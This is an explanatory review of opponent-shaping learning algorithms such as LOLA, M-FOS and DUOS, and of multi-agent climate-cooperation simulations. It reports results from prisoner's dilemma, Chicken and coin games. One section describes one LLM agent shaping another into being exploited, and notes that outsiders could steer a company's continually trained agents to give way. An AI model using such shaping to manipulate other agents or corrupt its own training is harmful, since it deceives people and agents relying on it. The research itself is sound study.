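A LOLA agent estimates its payoff after the opponent's next learning step. It assumes the opponent is a naive learner, calculates the step such a learner would take, and works out how changing its own policy would alter that step.

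The calculation is short for a single round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents again cooperate with probabilities p and q, and the first agent's payoff is 1 + 4q − p − pq. The second agent's gradient is −(1 + p), so if its learning rate is η, its next step changes q by −η(1 + p). When the first agent raises p, this step changes at a rate of −η. Each unit by which q rises is worth 4 − p to the first agent. Multiplying the two gives the shaping term that LOLA adds to the naive gradient:

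−(1 + q) − η(4 − p).

The shaping term is negative, so it also makes the agent less likely to cooperate. If both agents cooperate half the time and both learning rates are 0.1, the shaping term changes the gradient from −1.5 to −1.85, and the probability of cooperating drops to 0.315 in one step instead of 0.35.

Looking ahead makes things worse here because the opponent gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator but only 1 by defecting on a defector. The more the first agent cooperates, the faster its opponent learns to defect. In the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting gains the opponent 1 point in both cases, so the first agent's choice has no effect on what its opponent learns, and the shaping term for a single round is zero.

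### Why shaping needs a response

An agent can teach an opponent to cooperate only by responding to the opponent's actions in a way that makes cooperation more rewarding for the opponent. In a simple example from Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, a proposer offers to divide $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. If the responder rejects the unequal split, both get nothing.

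A naive responder learns to accept $2, because it is better than nothing. But the proposer earns more by offering the equal split if the responder accepts the unequal one less than five eighths of the time. A LOLA responder takes this into account and, under some conditions, learns to reject unequal offers more often. It can influence the proposer because it moves second. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players move at once, so neither can make its cooperation conditional on the other's move.

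Agents that meet repeatedly can make their cooperation depend on each other's past moves. Suppose again that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, and let r be the agent's chance of cooperating after its partner has cooperated minus its chance after its partner has defected. The partner then gains 2r − 1 on average from making one more cooperative move. If the agent raises r from 0.4 to 0.6, this gain rises from −0.2 to +0.2, and a naive partner starts to learn cooperation instead of defection. An agent that ignores past moves has an r of 0, so it gives its partner no reason to cooperate however often they meet.

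LOLA's shaping term gives an agent a reason to reciprocate, because it counts the effect on the partner's later learning.

Agents can respond to predictions of each other's moves instead of to past moves. In Hutter's experiments, agents played single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each could predict how the other would act towards it and choose accordingly. To avoid an endless loop of predictions about predictions, each had to choose without predicting at least once in a thousand times. Two naive learners still learned to defect, but two LOLA learners almost always ended up cooperating when they assumed that the opponent's learning steps were about three times as large as they really were.

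Hutter also started naive learners close to a policy of cooperating only if they predicted that their partner would cooperate. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than checking first when the partner nearly always reciprocates, so each naive learner gradually stopped checking, which left it open to exploitation. LOLA learners kept checking because the shaping term includes the loss from tempting the partner to defect.

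### What LOLA achieved

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 for constant cooperation, while naive learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. When the LOLA agents estimated the gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, they averaged −1.17.

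Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows the average reward per round for the learner named on the left.

| | The other is naive | The other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent in this game does better using LOLA whatever the other agent does, so choosing a learning method is not itself a dilemma. A LOLA agent gets more than a naive partner, but the partner still gets more than it would with another naive learner. Deeper anticipation did not help. An agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA, and looked ahead accordingly, got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, when it could have got −1.04 by using LOLA itself.

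LOLA also stabilised learning in matching pennies, the coin game in which naive learners kept adjusting to each other without settling. In 99 percent of cases, LOLA agents learned to play heads half the time. An agent that exploits a small imbalance gains now but becomes easier to exploit after the opponent's next learning step, and LOLA accounts for both effects.

A harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60 percent when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves instead of reading it directly.

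The gap between 80 and 60 percent matters because a real competitor does not reveal its policy. LOLA also requires information about the opponent's rewards and learning method. Results in larger games have been fragile. Lu and colleagues cite later work in which a refined version of LOLA achieved little even in a simplified Coin Game whose agents shared all rewards.

### When both expect the other to give way

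A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it can lead agents away from stable outcomes that naive learners would reach.

Hutter analyses an example from the paper that introduced a correction, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS). Two players choose numbers x and y, and their payoffs are

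2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)².

In a small pollution dilemma, each player benefits from its own emissions and suffers from the total. The players' joint payoff is highest, at 0.5, when their emissions total 0.5. Two naive learners settle on a total of 1 and a joint payoff of 0. If two LOLA learners each assume a learning rate of 0.1 for the other, the total rises to 1.31 and the joint payoff falls to −0.82. Each emits more because it expects the other to cut back, much as countries did when they shared a stock of carbon dioxide and could count on others to offset their emissions.

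SOS multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. The factor shrinks when shaping would pull the agent too far from the direction it would take by only anticipating the opponent's move, and it falls to zero wherever a naive learner would stop. Two SOS learners therefore return to a total of 1 in this game. But when Hutter paired an SOS learner with a LOLA learner, the LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner. Choosing between the two methods is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides do better if both use SOS, but each does better by using LOLA.

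COLA, short for consistent LOLA, drops the false assumption that the opponent is naive. It fits a neural network to both agents' learning rules so that each rule is a correct response to the other. This avoids an endless chain in which each agent anticipates the other's anticipation. Another refinement, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), or POLA, limits how far an agent's behaviour moves in each learning step, because the same change to a network's numbers can alter its behaviour slightly or drastically.

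Mutual arrogance does the most damage in Chicken. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, where 0 now stands for a crash, and the two drivers yield with probabilities p and q, the first driver's payoff is p + 5q − 3pq. Its naive gradient is 1 − 3q, and the same derivation as before gives a shaping term of −3η(5 − 3p). When neither driver ever yields, the naive gradient is 1, so a naive learner starts to yield, but the shaping term is −15η. A driver that assumes its opponent's learning rate is above 1/15 therefore keeps going straight, because it expects the opponent to swerve.

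Suppose both drivers start with an even chance of yielding, and all learning rates are 0.1. After five steps neither ever yields, so they crash every time. The crashes do not correct the error, because each driver keeps expecting the other to learn from them.

Lu and colleagues confirmed the problem experimentally in a repeated Chicken game, where each player loses 100 in a crash and a player that goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves. Two naive learners averaged 0, while two LOLA learners averaged −86, which means they crashed about 86 percent of the time. LOLA earned 0.94 of a possible 1 with the same aggressive policy against a naive opponent.

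Part of the failure comes from the original LOLA formula, which extrapolates linearly from the effect of a small learning step and is therefore misleading when the assumed step is large. When Hutter calculated the effect exactly, two LOLA learners most often both swerved for some intermediate step sizes. With the linear approximation and a large assumed step, both LOLA and SOS learners drove straight at each other. SOS limits the shaping term, but it still relies on a forecast of the opponent's next step, and here the forecast was wrong.

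Even without crashes, anticipating each other's learning did little to settle which player should yield. In Hutter's Chicken game, each player gets 30 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. A LOLA learner that assumed its opponent's learning step was 3 averaged 33 against one that assumed a step of 1, which averaged about 10. Developers would therefore have reason to build agents that assume the larger step. But two such agents averaged about 21 each, barely more than the average of 20 for naive learners when one always yields. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same difference in assumed steps gave no advantage.

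### Planning over many updates

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, although teaching an opponent may take hundreds. Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) therefore treats the whole learning process as a game of its own, in which each move is the choice of a policy for an entire repeated game. After each move, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses again. M-FOS aims to maximise its total reward over 100 such updates. It learns by trial and error how its choices affect later rewards, so it needs no formula for the opponent's learning.

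M-FOS was very good at exploitation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. The naive learner averaged −2.14 and would have done better by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its opponent had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between exploiting that cooperation and restoring enough of it to continue.

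M-FOS could push the naive learner's score below −2 only because that learner adapts slowly. Against an opponent that always found the best reply, M-FOS averaged −0.71 with a policy close to extortion, a strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortionist cooperates just often enough to make cooperation its opponent's best reply, but keeps most of the gains.

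With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a player can guarantee that its average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. To do this, it cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only its opponent defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortionist averages 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. The opponent has no better reply than always cooperating, because any defection that reduces the extortionist's gain also reduces its own.

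M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result depended on the training method; Lu and colleagues tried two and reported the better one for each pairing. With the other method, both agents scored about −1, the result of mutual cooperation. LOLA can therefore be exploited, but not every far-sighted learner learns to do so.

Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 against each other, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. This schedule was necessary because two M-FOS agents that simply train together are again independent learners, now in the larger game, and they face the problem described in the last section there even though they look further ahead.

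In Chicken, two M-FOS agents trained on this schedule avoided crashes and averaged −0.01. M-FOS lost to LOLA, −0.94 to 0.87, when it had to start with a random policy, because LOLA committed to going straight before M-FOS could respond. When M-FOS could also choose its first policy, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5, consistent with the usual advantage of committing first in Chicken.

### How being exploitable can lead to cooperation

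Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that always defects and never adapts, because nothing will change its behavior. Agents can exploit an opponent that does adapt, but they have to cooperate some of the time to do so, since it learns to cooperate only if cooperating benefits it. The chance to exploit it therefore gives them a reason to stop defecting.

If both players adapt and both try extortion, neither can keep it up. Suppose each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, measured above the mutual defection payoff of 1. Both demands can be met only if neither player gains anything, so each gets 1. Each would do better to give in, because a player that always cooperates with a threefold extortionist gets 1.91. Attempts at extortion by both players can therefore make both more cooperative.

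Weis and colleagues tested this explanation, which they took from earlier work by Meulemans and colleagues, in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma from the last section. Their agents are sequence models, the kind of neural network behind language models. Such a network can adapt within a game by reading the moves so far, without any change to its trained weights, a process called in-context learning.

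The researchers broke the process into three steps. They first trained an agent only against players with fixed random rules, and it learned to work out each opponent's rule during the game and switch to the best reply. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by cooperating just enough to draw it into cooperating more. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other into more cooperation during the games, training reinforced the change, and both became cooperative.

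In a mixed population, an agent adapts quickly within each game, which lets others exploit it. Over many games, slower updates to its network also train it to exploit other agents that adapt.

Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without giving the agents a formula for how their opponents learn or training a separate class of far-sighted agents. But their explanation requires both sides to be able to adapt and to exploit. The frozen agent in the second step also adapted, and doing so only hurt it. An agent that adapts when its rival does not is in the same position as the naive learner against M-FOS.

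### Making shaping cheaper

LOLA and its refinements have to calculate how one agent's learning step changes with the other agent's policy. For large neural networks, this calculation is noisy and takes a lot of compute. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a product of two numbers that are easier to estimate.

Reinforcement learning often uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average prospects in the same situation. An ordinary agent chooses an action more often if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second part. In round t, the agent uses

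A₁(t) + βγ × [sum of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k] × A₂(t).

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its opponent's, γ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The agent adds up how well the interaction has gone for it so far and multiplies the sum by how good the present action is for the opponent. It therefore favours actions that help the opponent if things have gone well, and actions that hurt the opponent if they have gone badly.

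Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its opponent, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the formula gives −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent learns to cooperate more. If they add up to −2, the formula gives −1.5, and the agent learns to cooperate less. The agent thus learns to reward and punish its opponent much as tit-for-tat does, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the agents did learn something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected could not exploit them.

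The formula assumes that the opponent seeks its own reward and chooses better actions more often. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's shaping term also multiplies the two agents' advantages together, so the methods have more in common than their derivations suggest. They also prove that Advantage Alignment does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached. This makes cooperation stable once the agents have found it, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and the formula does not move agents out of it.

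The agent still needs to estimate what each action is worth to its opponent. A company may be able to guess what its competitor wants, but if it guessed wrong, it would reward the wrong behaviour.

### Shaping without seeing inside the opponent

The most recent of these methods, DUOS, uses only what an agent can observe while playing. In the preprint *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to discover the learning rule. After each match, the network takes in the agent's own payoff table, its policy, and the moves and rewards the agent has seen, then outputs a change to the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation.

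Training adjusts the network to maximise the agent's reward over a "lifetime" of 100 matches. In the first phase, the opponent is a copy of the agent in 40 percent of lifetimes and a naive learner in another 40 percent. In the rest, the opponent either almost always cooperates or almost always defects. Lee and colleagues then train new opponents to exploit the current rule and add them to the mix. In matching pennies, this reduced the most that such an opponent could gain from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. The network stops changing after training, but it continues to update the agent's policy.

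The researchers compared DUOS with earlier methods in five games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, a stag hunt and the Coin Game. In the first four, each pair of methods played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches, of 20 rounds each. A method's score was its average reward against all the other methods. The table rescales the scores so that the best method in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It lists the four methods that Lee and colleagues ranked overall, since only these played all five games. SHAPER is a simplified successor to M-FOS that relies on its memory of past matches.

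| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

DUOS came first on average but in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma. It was second in matching pennies, third in Chicken and the Coin Game, and fifth in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma it scored less than its opponent in six of eight pairings but still had the highest average, as tit-for-tat did in Axelrod's tournament. This is possible because an agent scores more when both get 3 than when it beats its opponent by 2.1 to 1.3.

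DUOS exploited a naive learner. Both began by cooperating about half the time, but by the end of a lifetime the naive learner cooperated in 93 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16 percent. To check that this came from shaping, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated only 14 percent of the time, so it had been responding to DUOS's policy changes. Against a copy of itself, DUOS reached 99.8 percent mutual cooperation in the final rounds.

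In Chicken, the naive learner scored higher than DUOS, SHAPER and M-FOS. SHAPER and M-FOS went straight and DUOS did not yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit, because in this tournament they had trained only against naive learners. The M-FOS agents that avoided crashes in the study by Lu and colleagues had also trained against each other. Looking far ahead therefore does not prevent crashes in Chicken if an agent has trained only against opponents that give way.

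DUOS played Chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes its results in those two games more impressive, but it scored higher in both when trained on them directly. In the Coin Game, the rule it discovered was almost identical to an ordinary learning method and did no shaping. The method has not yet worked in a game that requires more than a choice between two options.

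The ranking also depends on which methods the tournament included. It left out Advantage Alignment because the researchers could not reproduce that method's published results, which could reflect a problem with the method or with their attempt. Lee and colleagues designed both DUOS and the tournament, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Can language models shape each other?

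Companies increasingly use language models as agents that interact with other agents, and may keep training them on records of those interactions. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one model can influence what another learns from such interactions. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters. They chose between two options by producing one short token, such as a letter, and could not talk to each other.

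One copy, a naive learner, received the rules and the result of the last round, and updated itself after each game of 20 rounds. The other copy, the shaper, also received a running count of all earlier results, such as how often both had cooperated. It updated itself only after five games, so it could learn how its play in early games affected its opponent's behaviour in later ones. After training, each pair played another 100 games.

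| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got nearly the highest possible payoff. Its opponent got 0.10 per round, although it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent continued to cooperate, and finally let it decline almost to nothing. This worked just as well against opponents that were initially less inclined to cooperate. An ordinary learner given a similar running count did not achieve the same result, so the count alone does not explain it.

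In the stag hunt, the shaper had no reason to exploit anyone. Two naive learners settled on hunting hares in 90 percent of training runs, but with a shaper, every run ended with both players hunting the stag. Shaping harmed the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma but solved the problem of mistrust in the stag hunt, so its value depends on the game, as with the remedies for developers and states.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also report full cooperation in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but they had changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. The naive opponent kept its ordinary rewards and learned to cooperate, with an average reward of 2.86. This is good evidence that a well-meaning agent can teach a selfish one to cooperate, but it does not show that two selfish language models would teach each other, and the study never paired two shapers.

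A larger model that reasons before it acts might notice that it is losing and stop cooperating, or it might exploit others more effectively. Letting agents send messages could also change the results, since they could make promises or threats. Until someone tests this, the clearest risk is to a company that keeps training its agents on their dealings with outsiders. An outsider could teach those agents to give way through ordinary interaction alone, and each update would look to the company like an improvement.

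## Does anticipating others' learning still help with many players and in a climate problem?

Nearly all the opponent-shaping results so far come from two-player games, but AI development involves several leading companies and climate policy involves nearly two hundred countries. Souly and colleagues say they were the first to test opponent shaping with more than two players. They tested SHAPER, the memory-based successor to M-FOS, in games with three, four and five players and compared it with LOLA and with naive learners.

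### From two players to five

Each episode had 100 rounds, and in each round every player chose to cooperate or defect. The naive learners updated their policies after each episode. SHAPER kept a memory of what had happened but updated its policy only after a trial of 1,000 episodes, so it could learn how its early play changed the others' later behaviour. The researchers ran each experiment five times, each with a different random seed.

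Two of the four games are the many-player prisoner's dilemma and the threshold game from the first section, which Souly and colleagues call the tragedy of the commons. The third, Snowdrift, resembles Chicken. One player can clear a snowed-in road alone, those who shovel split a fixed amount of work, and everyone can then drive.

The fourth is a stag hunt, but unlike the two-player version it allows free-riding. At least three of the five players have to hunt to catch anything. Each hunter gives up 3, and the whole group shares a catch that grows with the number of hunters. If three hunt, each hunter gains 0.6 overall and each of the others gains 3.6. If all five hunt, each gains 3, but a player that stays at home while the other four hunt gains 4.8.

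A single SHAPER among naive learners usually raised total welfare, and in most games it raised it more than LOLA did. The advantage shrank as the groups grew, until neither method reliably beat naive learning.

One reason may be that the shaper has only one response to share among all the learners, as a simple calculation illustrates. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives each of the others 2. Suppose a shaper cooperates only if everyone else cooperated in the last round, and the others still choose at random. A single naive partner that cooperates loses 1 point and gets 2 back. With two naive partners, each gets the 2 points only if the other also cooperated, so cooperating brings back 1 point on average and breaks even. With four, it brings back 0.25. If the shaper instead cooperates whenever at least two of the four did, this rises to 0.75, which is still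 less than the 1 point lost by cooperating.

The gain in total welfare was not always shared equally. SHAPER exploited the others in every three-player game. In larger groups, it either scored about as much as the naive learners or exploited them heavily, especially in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. Where it could not exploit anyone, it sometimes took a lower reward to avoid the worst outcome for the group.

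### When several players shape

Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers in each group.

| Game | Who has to cooperate | Effect of adding shapers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Every cooperator adds to the total | Welfare peaks when about a third of the players shape |
| Snowdrift | One player | Welfare rises |
| Tragedy of the commons | A majority | No improvement |
| Stag hunt | A majority | No improvement |

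In Snowdrift, adding shapers makes it easier to settle which naive learner will shovel, but in the prisoner's dilemma, when most players are shapers, they exploit the few remaining naive learners so heavily that the total payoff falls.

The games that need a majority to cooperate are the most worrying for anyone who hopes far-sighted parties will solve a shared problem. Two shapers coordinated in the three-player games, where only one player can defect without breaking the majority. One shaper defected and the other cooperated, which left the naive learner to cooperate and complete the majority. With more players or more shapers, the shapers failed to coordinate.

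The training conditions were also favourable. The researchers improved the shapers through simulated evolution in which whole groups competed, and a shaper never played with members of another group. Rival companies would not have developed their strategies together.

How hard these games are depends on more than the number of players. In the tragedy of the commons, at least three players must contribute whether the group has four members or five, so learners that start by choosing at random reach the good outcome by chance more often in the group of five (50 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent in the group of four).

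But the three-player version, in which two have to pay, also has a 50 percent chance of success if everyone chooses at random, and the shapers coordinated in that version but not with five players. The difference is in the incentives. If the others choose at random, a player's payment has a 50 percent chance of deciding the outcome with three players and 37.5 percent with four or five. Both are below the 60 percent that would make paying worthwhile, but a learner has a stronger incentive to defect in the larger games.

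### An economy under climate risk

*InvestESG* (Hou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives players decisions more like those of running a company than choosing between two options for 100 rounds. It simulates an economy in which five companies and three investors face climate risk from 2021 to 2120. Each company starts with $10 trillion and decides every year what share of its capital to spend on cutting emissions (mitigation). Each investor starts with $16 trillion and chooses which companies to fund. Investors may care only about profit, or also about a company's ESG score, which rates its environmental, social and governance record and in this simulation reflects its spending on mitigation.

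Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought can each strike in any year and destroy part of every company's capital. For each of the three, the risk in year t is

initial risk + μt/(1 + λU).

Here μ is the speed at which the risk grows without mitigation, U is the companies' total spending on mitigation so far, and λ is the effectiveness of that spending. The risk of extreme heat starts at 28 percent a year and reaches 94 percent by 2100 if nobody spends anything. If spending has raised λU to 1 by then, the increase is half as large and the risk is 61 percent. Halving the increase again takes twice as much money as the first halving did. No amount of spending removes the initial risk, so the chance of at least one disaster in a year never falls below 48 percent.

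A company bears the whole cost of its mitigation but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the five companies are equal and a dollar of mitigation saves each of them x dollars in losses. If x is above 1, even a selfish company will spend the dollar. If x is below 0.20, the dollar saves the five companies less than a dollar in total. They face a dilemma only if x is between 0.20 and 1, because the group then gains from mitigation that no selfish company would choose to fund.

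Hou and colleagues concluded that their economy was in the middle range. They compared companies that spent 0.5 percent of their capital on mitigation every year with companies that spent nothing. When investors cared only about profit, a company always did better by spending nothing, but average profits rose with the number of companies that mitigated.

They then let companies and investors learn. Publishing ESG scores made little difference if investors ignored them, but companies mitigated more as investors gave the scores more weight. When two investors cared strongly about the scores and the third did not, one company became the main mitigator and attracted the first two investors' money, while the other companies concentrated on profit. Telling companies the current climate risk also helped. With no investors, this information alone lowered the final risk to about 70 percent, so some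 of the failure to mitigate came from ignorance rather than free-riding.

### A dilemma that had to be put in

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment, the computationally light form of shaping from the last section, to this economy. The researchers first had to deal with the fact that the default simulation contained almost no dilemma, with a price of anarchy close to 1. Even investors who cared so much about ESG scores that they effectively ignored profit hardly changed total wealth or mitigation. When every company spent 0.5 percent a year, the policy that Hou and colleagues had treated as cooperation, final wealth was about 3,500 in the simulation's units, compared with about 4,000 for ordinary selfish learners.

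Hou and colleagues used the same random numbers for the climate events in every training episode. Mitigation then prevents the same disasters each time, which probably makes its benefit much easier to learn. Duque and colleagues drew new random numbers for each episode, so their learners might have missed a real benefit. The wealth comparison is evidence against this explanation because the mitigating companies followed a fixed rule rather than learning, but it covers only one level of spending.

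Companies also give up large returns when they spend on mitigation. Their capital grows by 10 percent a year before climate losses, in line with the long-run return on American shares. At that rate, a dollar left in the business in 2021 could become about $2,000 by 2101.

Duque and colleagues then proved that a dilemma exists for some values of λ in a simplified economy where investors never move their money, each investor funds a single company, and nobody has mitigated before. The proof follows the same logic as the example with x. If mitigation is ineffective enough, nobody should pay for it, and if it is effective enough, selfish companies will pay. Since mitigation also benefits other companies, it becomes worthwhile for the group at a lower level of effectiveness than for any one company.

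The proof shows that the middle range exists but not where it lies in the full simulation, so the researchers tried multiplying λ by 1, 50, 70 and 100. They chose 70 because the behavior of agents with different ESG incentives differed most at that value. In a separate test with one company and one investor, where nobody else could benefit from mitigation, spending rose sharply once the multiplier passed about 30.

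Multiplying λ by 70 is a drastic change. Hou and colleagues had set λ so that $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year would limit warming to 1.5°C, a figure they took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. With the multiplier, about $33 billion a year has the same effect.

Duque and colleagues say that the adjustment captures the dilemma observed in the real world. It does create a dilemma, which is legitimate for testing a learning algorithm, but it overrides a parameter that Hou and colleagues had tied to a real cost, so the results apply to companies for which mitigation is extremely cheap. Counting deaths and other harms that do not appear in company accounts might have created a dilemma more realistically, because it would raise the benefit of mitigation without changing its cost.

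### Did shaping overcome free-riding?

In the adjusted economy, agents trained with Advantage Alignment reached the highest total wealth without any ESG incentive, beating even ordinary reinforcement learners whose investors cared about ESG scores. They also spent the least on mitigation and ended with the same climate risk as the others. They invested when the risk peaked, stopped afterwards and shared the cost, while the ordinary learners spent erratically throughout. Capital stayed evenly spread among the companies instead of gradually concentrating in a few.

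The selfish learners spent too much on prevention, and the shaping agents got better results by wasting less. In a pollution dilemma, everyone usually spends too little, as the five factories did, so these results do not seem to show that shaping solves free-riding.

Duque and colleagues also trained ordinary agents to maximise the group's total reward, which removes every conflict of interest and so rules out selfishness as a cause of failure. With more than two companies and two investors, these agents still failed to find the best policies, probably because of the familiar difficulty of learning from shared rewards in a large group. Advantage Alignment kept finding good policies with up to ten agents, so it may do better partly because it makes learning easier.

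The paper's explanation is that the method favours actions that help others when an agent's own past results have been better than expected. During training, the agent's expectations lag behind its improving policy, so its results beat expectations on average and it leans towards helping others. As expectations catch up, good and bad surprises cancel out and the bias fades, but by then it may have steered the group away from the bad equilibrium. A real company would have no reason to copy this estimation error, even though it helps the group.

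The comparison is also uneven because all companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one neural network, and all investors shared another, whereas each ordinary learner had its own. The researchers report that sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable but hurt the ordinary learners, so they used the better setup for each. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but companies that share a network follow a common policy, which real competitors do not have. The experiment also does not show how a single company trained with Advantage Alignment would fare among ordinary learners.

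Ten agents is twice as many as Souly and colleagues tested in their largest groups. Hou and colleagues had run their economy with 25 companies and 25 investors, but only with ordinary learners.

### Regions that negotiate

Other research keeps the learning method the same and changes the rules for how agents interact. In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) present RICE-N, a model of the world's climate and economy in which each region is a learning agent. It builds on RICE, a standard model by the economist William Nordhaus. RICE-N has 27 agents, according to *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), which proposes letting regions negotiate within their existing trade groups. In each five-year step, the regions negotiate before they produce, trade and emit.

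Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of negotiating. In the first, pairs of regions make each other offers. In the second, called Basic Club, regions join clubs with different levels of mitigation, and the clubs put tariffs on goods from regions that mitigate less. *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023), an entry in a competition based on RICE-N, gives examples on the model's scale. A club at level 9 charges a member of a level-7 club a tariff of at least 3, while a club at level 6 may charge a member of a level-8 club at most 2. A region can therefore lower the tariffs it faces by mitigating more.

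Both methods significantly reduced warming compared with no negotiation. Production fell slightly, and the regions shared the cost of cutting emissions more equally. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the club also sustained itself in the versions tested. The survey cites a warning by Zhang and colleagues that a uniform tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless richer ones share money or technology.

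These results are much more hopeful than Barrett's conclusion that large treaties achieve little when the possible gains are large. One reason may be that RICE-N makes promises easier to keep. In the competition version, an agreement limited what a region could do in the next step, so regions kept their promises automatically, except in some variants that allowed them to defect. The countries in Barrett's model also kept the treaties they signed, but they could do better by not signing. The club's tariffs are supposed to remove the temptation to stay out, as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol did.

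It is doubtful that the tariffs led regions to cut emissions, at least in the 2023 version. *AI4GCC* (2023), by the same team that entered Basic Club, tested how much tariffs lower a region's reward. It picked a region at random and compared its reward when the others charged it the maximum tariff, followed the usual rules or charged nothing. The differences were not significant. If tariffs don't lower a region's reward, the threat of them cannot explain why it cuts emissions.

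The learning algorithm may matter as much as the negotiating rules. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes that countries bind themselves to cuts that depend on what others commit to. In theory, rational countries should see at once that this lets them cooperate, but the learners supplied for the competition had trouble even in a much simpler environment. The paper attributes this to the algorithm, and calls its RICE-N results mixed and somewhat inconclusive. A companion paper by Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 3)*, adds that RICE-N leaves out social factors and groups other than governments. A negotiating rule could therefore fail in the simulation because the agents learn badly, or succeed because the model omits the people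 who would oppose it.

### What happens when agents can break their promises

In the most recent of these simulations, countries can break their agreements. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, train four identical countries that act once a year from 2016 to 2085. Each year, every country offers each of the others a promise and a request about cutting methane, accepts or rejects the offers it has received, and then decides what to do. A country that does less than it agreed to is penalized.

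All rewards are negative because they consist of costs. With medium climate damage, four countries that make equal efforts get −21.78 each, or −87.12 in total. If one cuts back, its reward rises to −21.69 and the others' rewards fall to −21.87, so each country has a small incentive to free-ride. The table shows what the countries learned in three runs at each level of penalty.

| Penalty for breaking an agreement | Total reward, without penalties paid | Peak warming |
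|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
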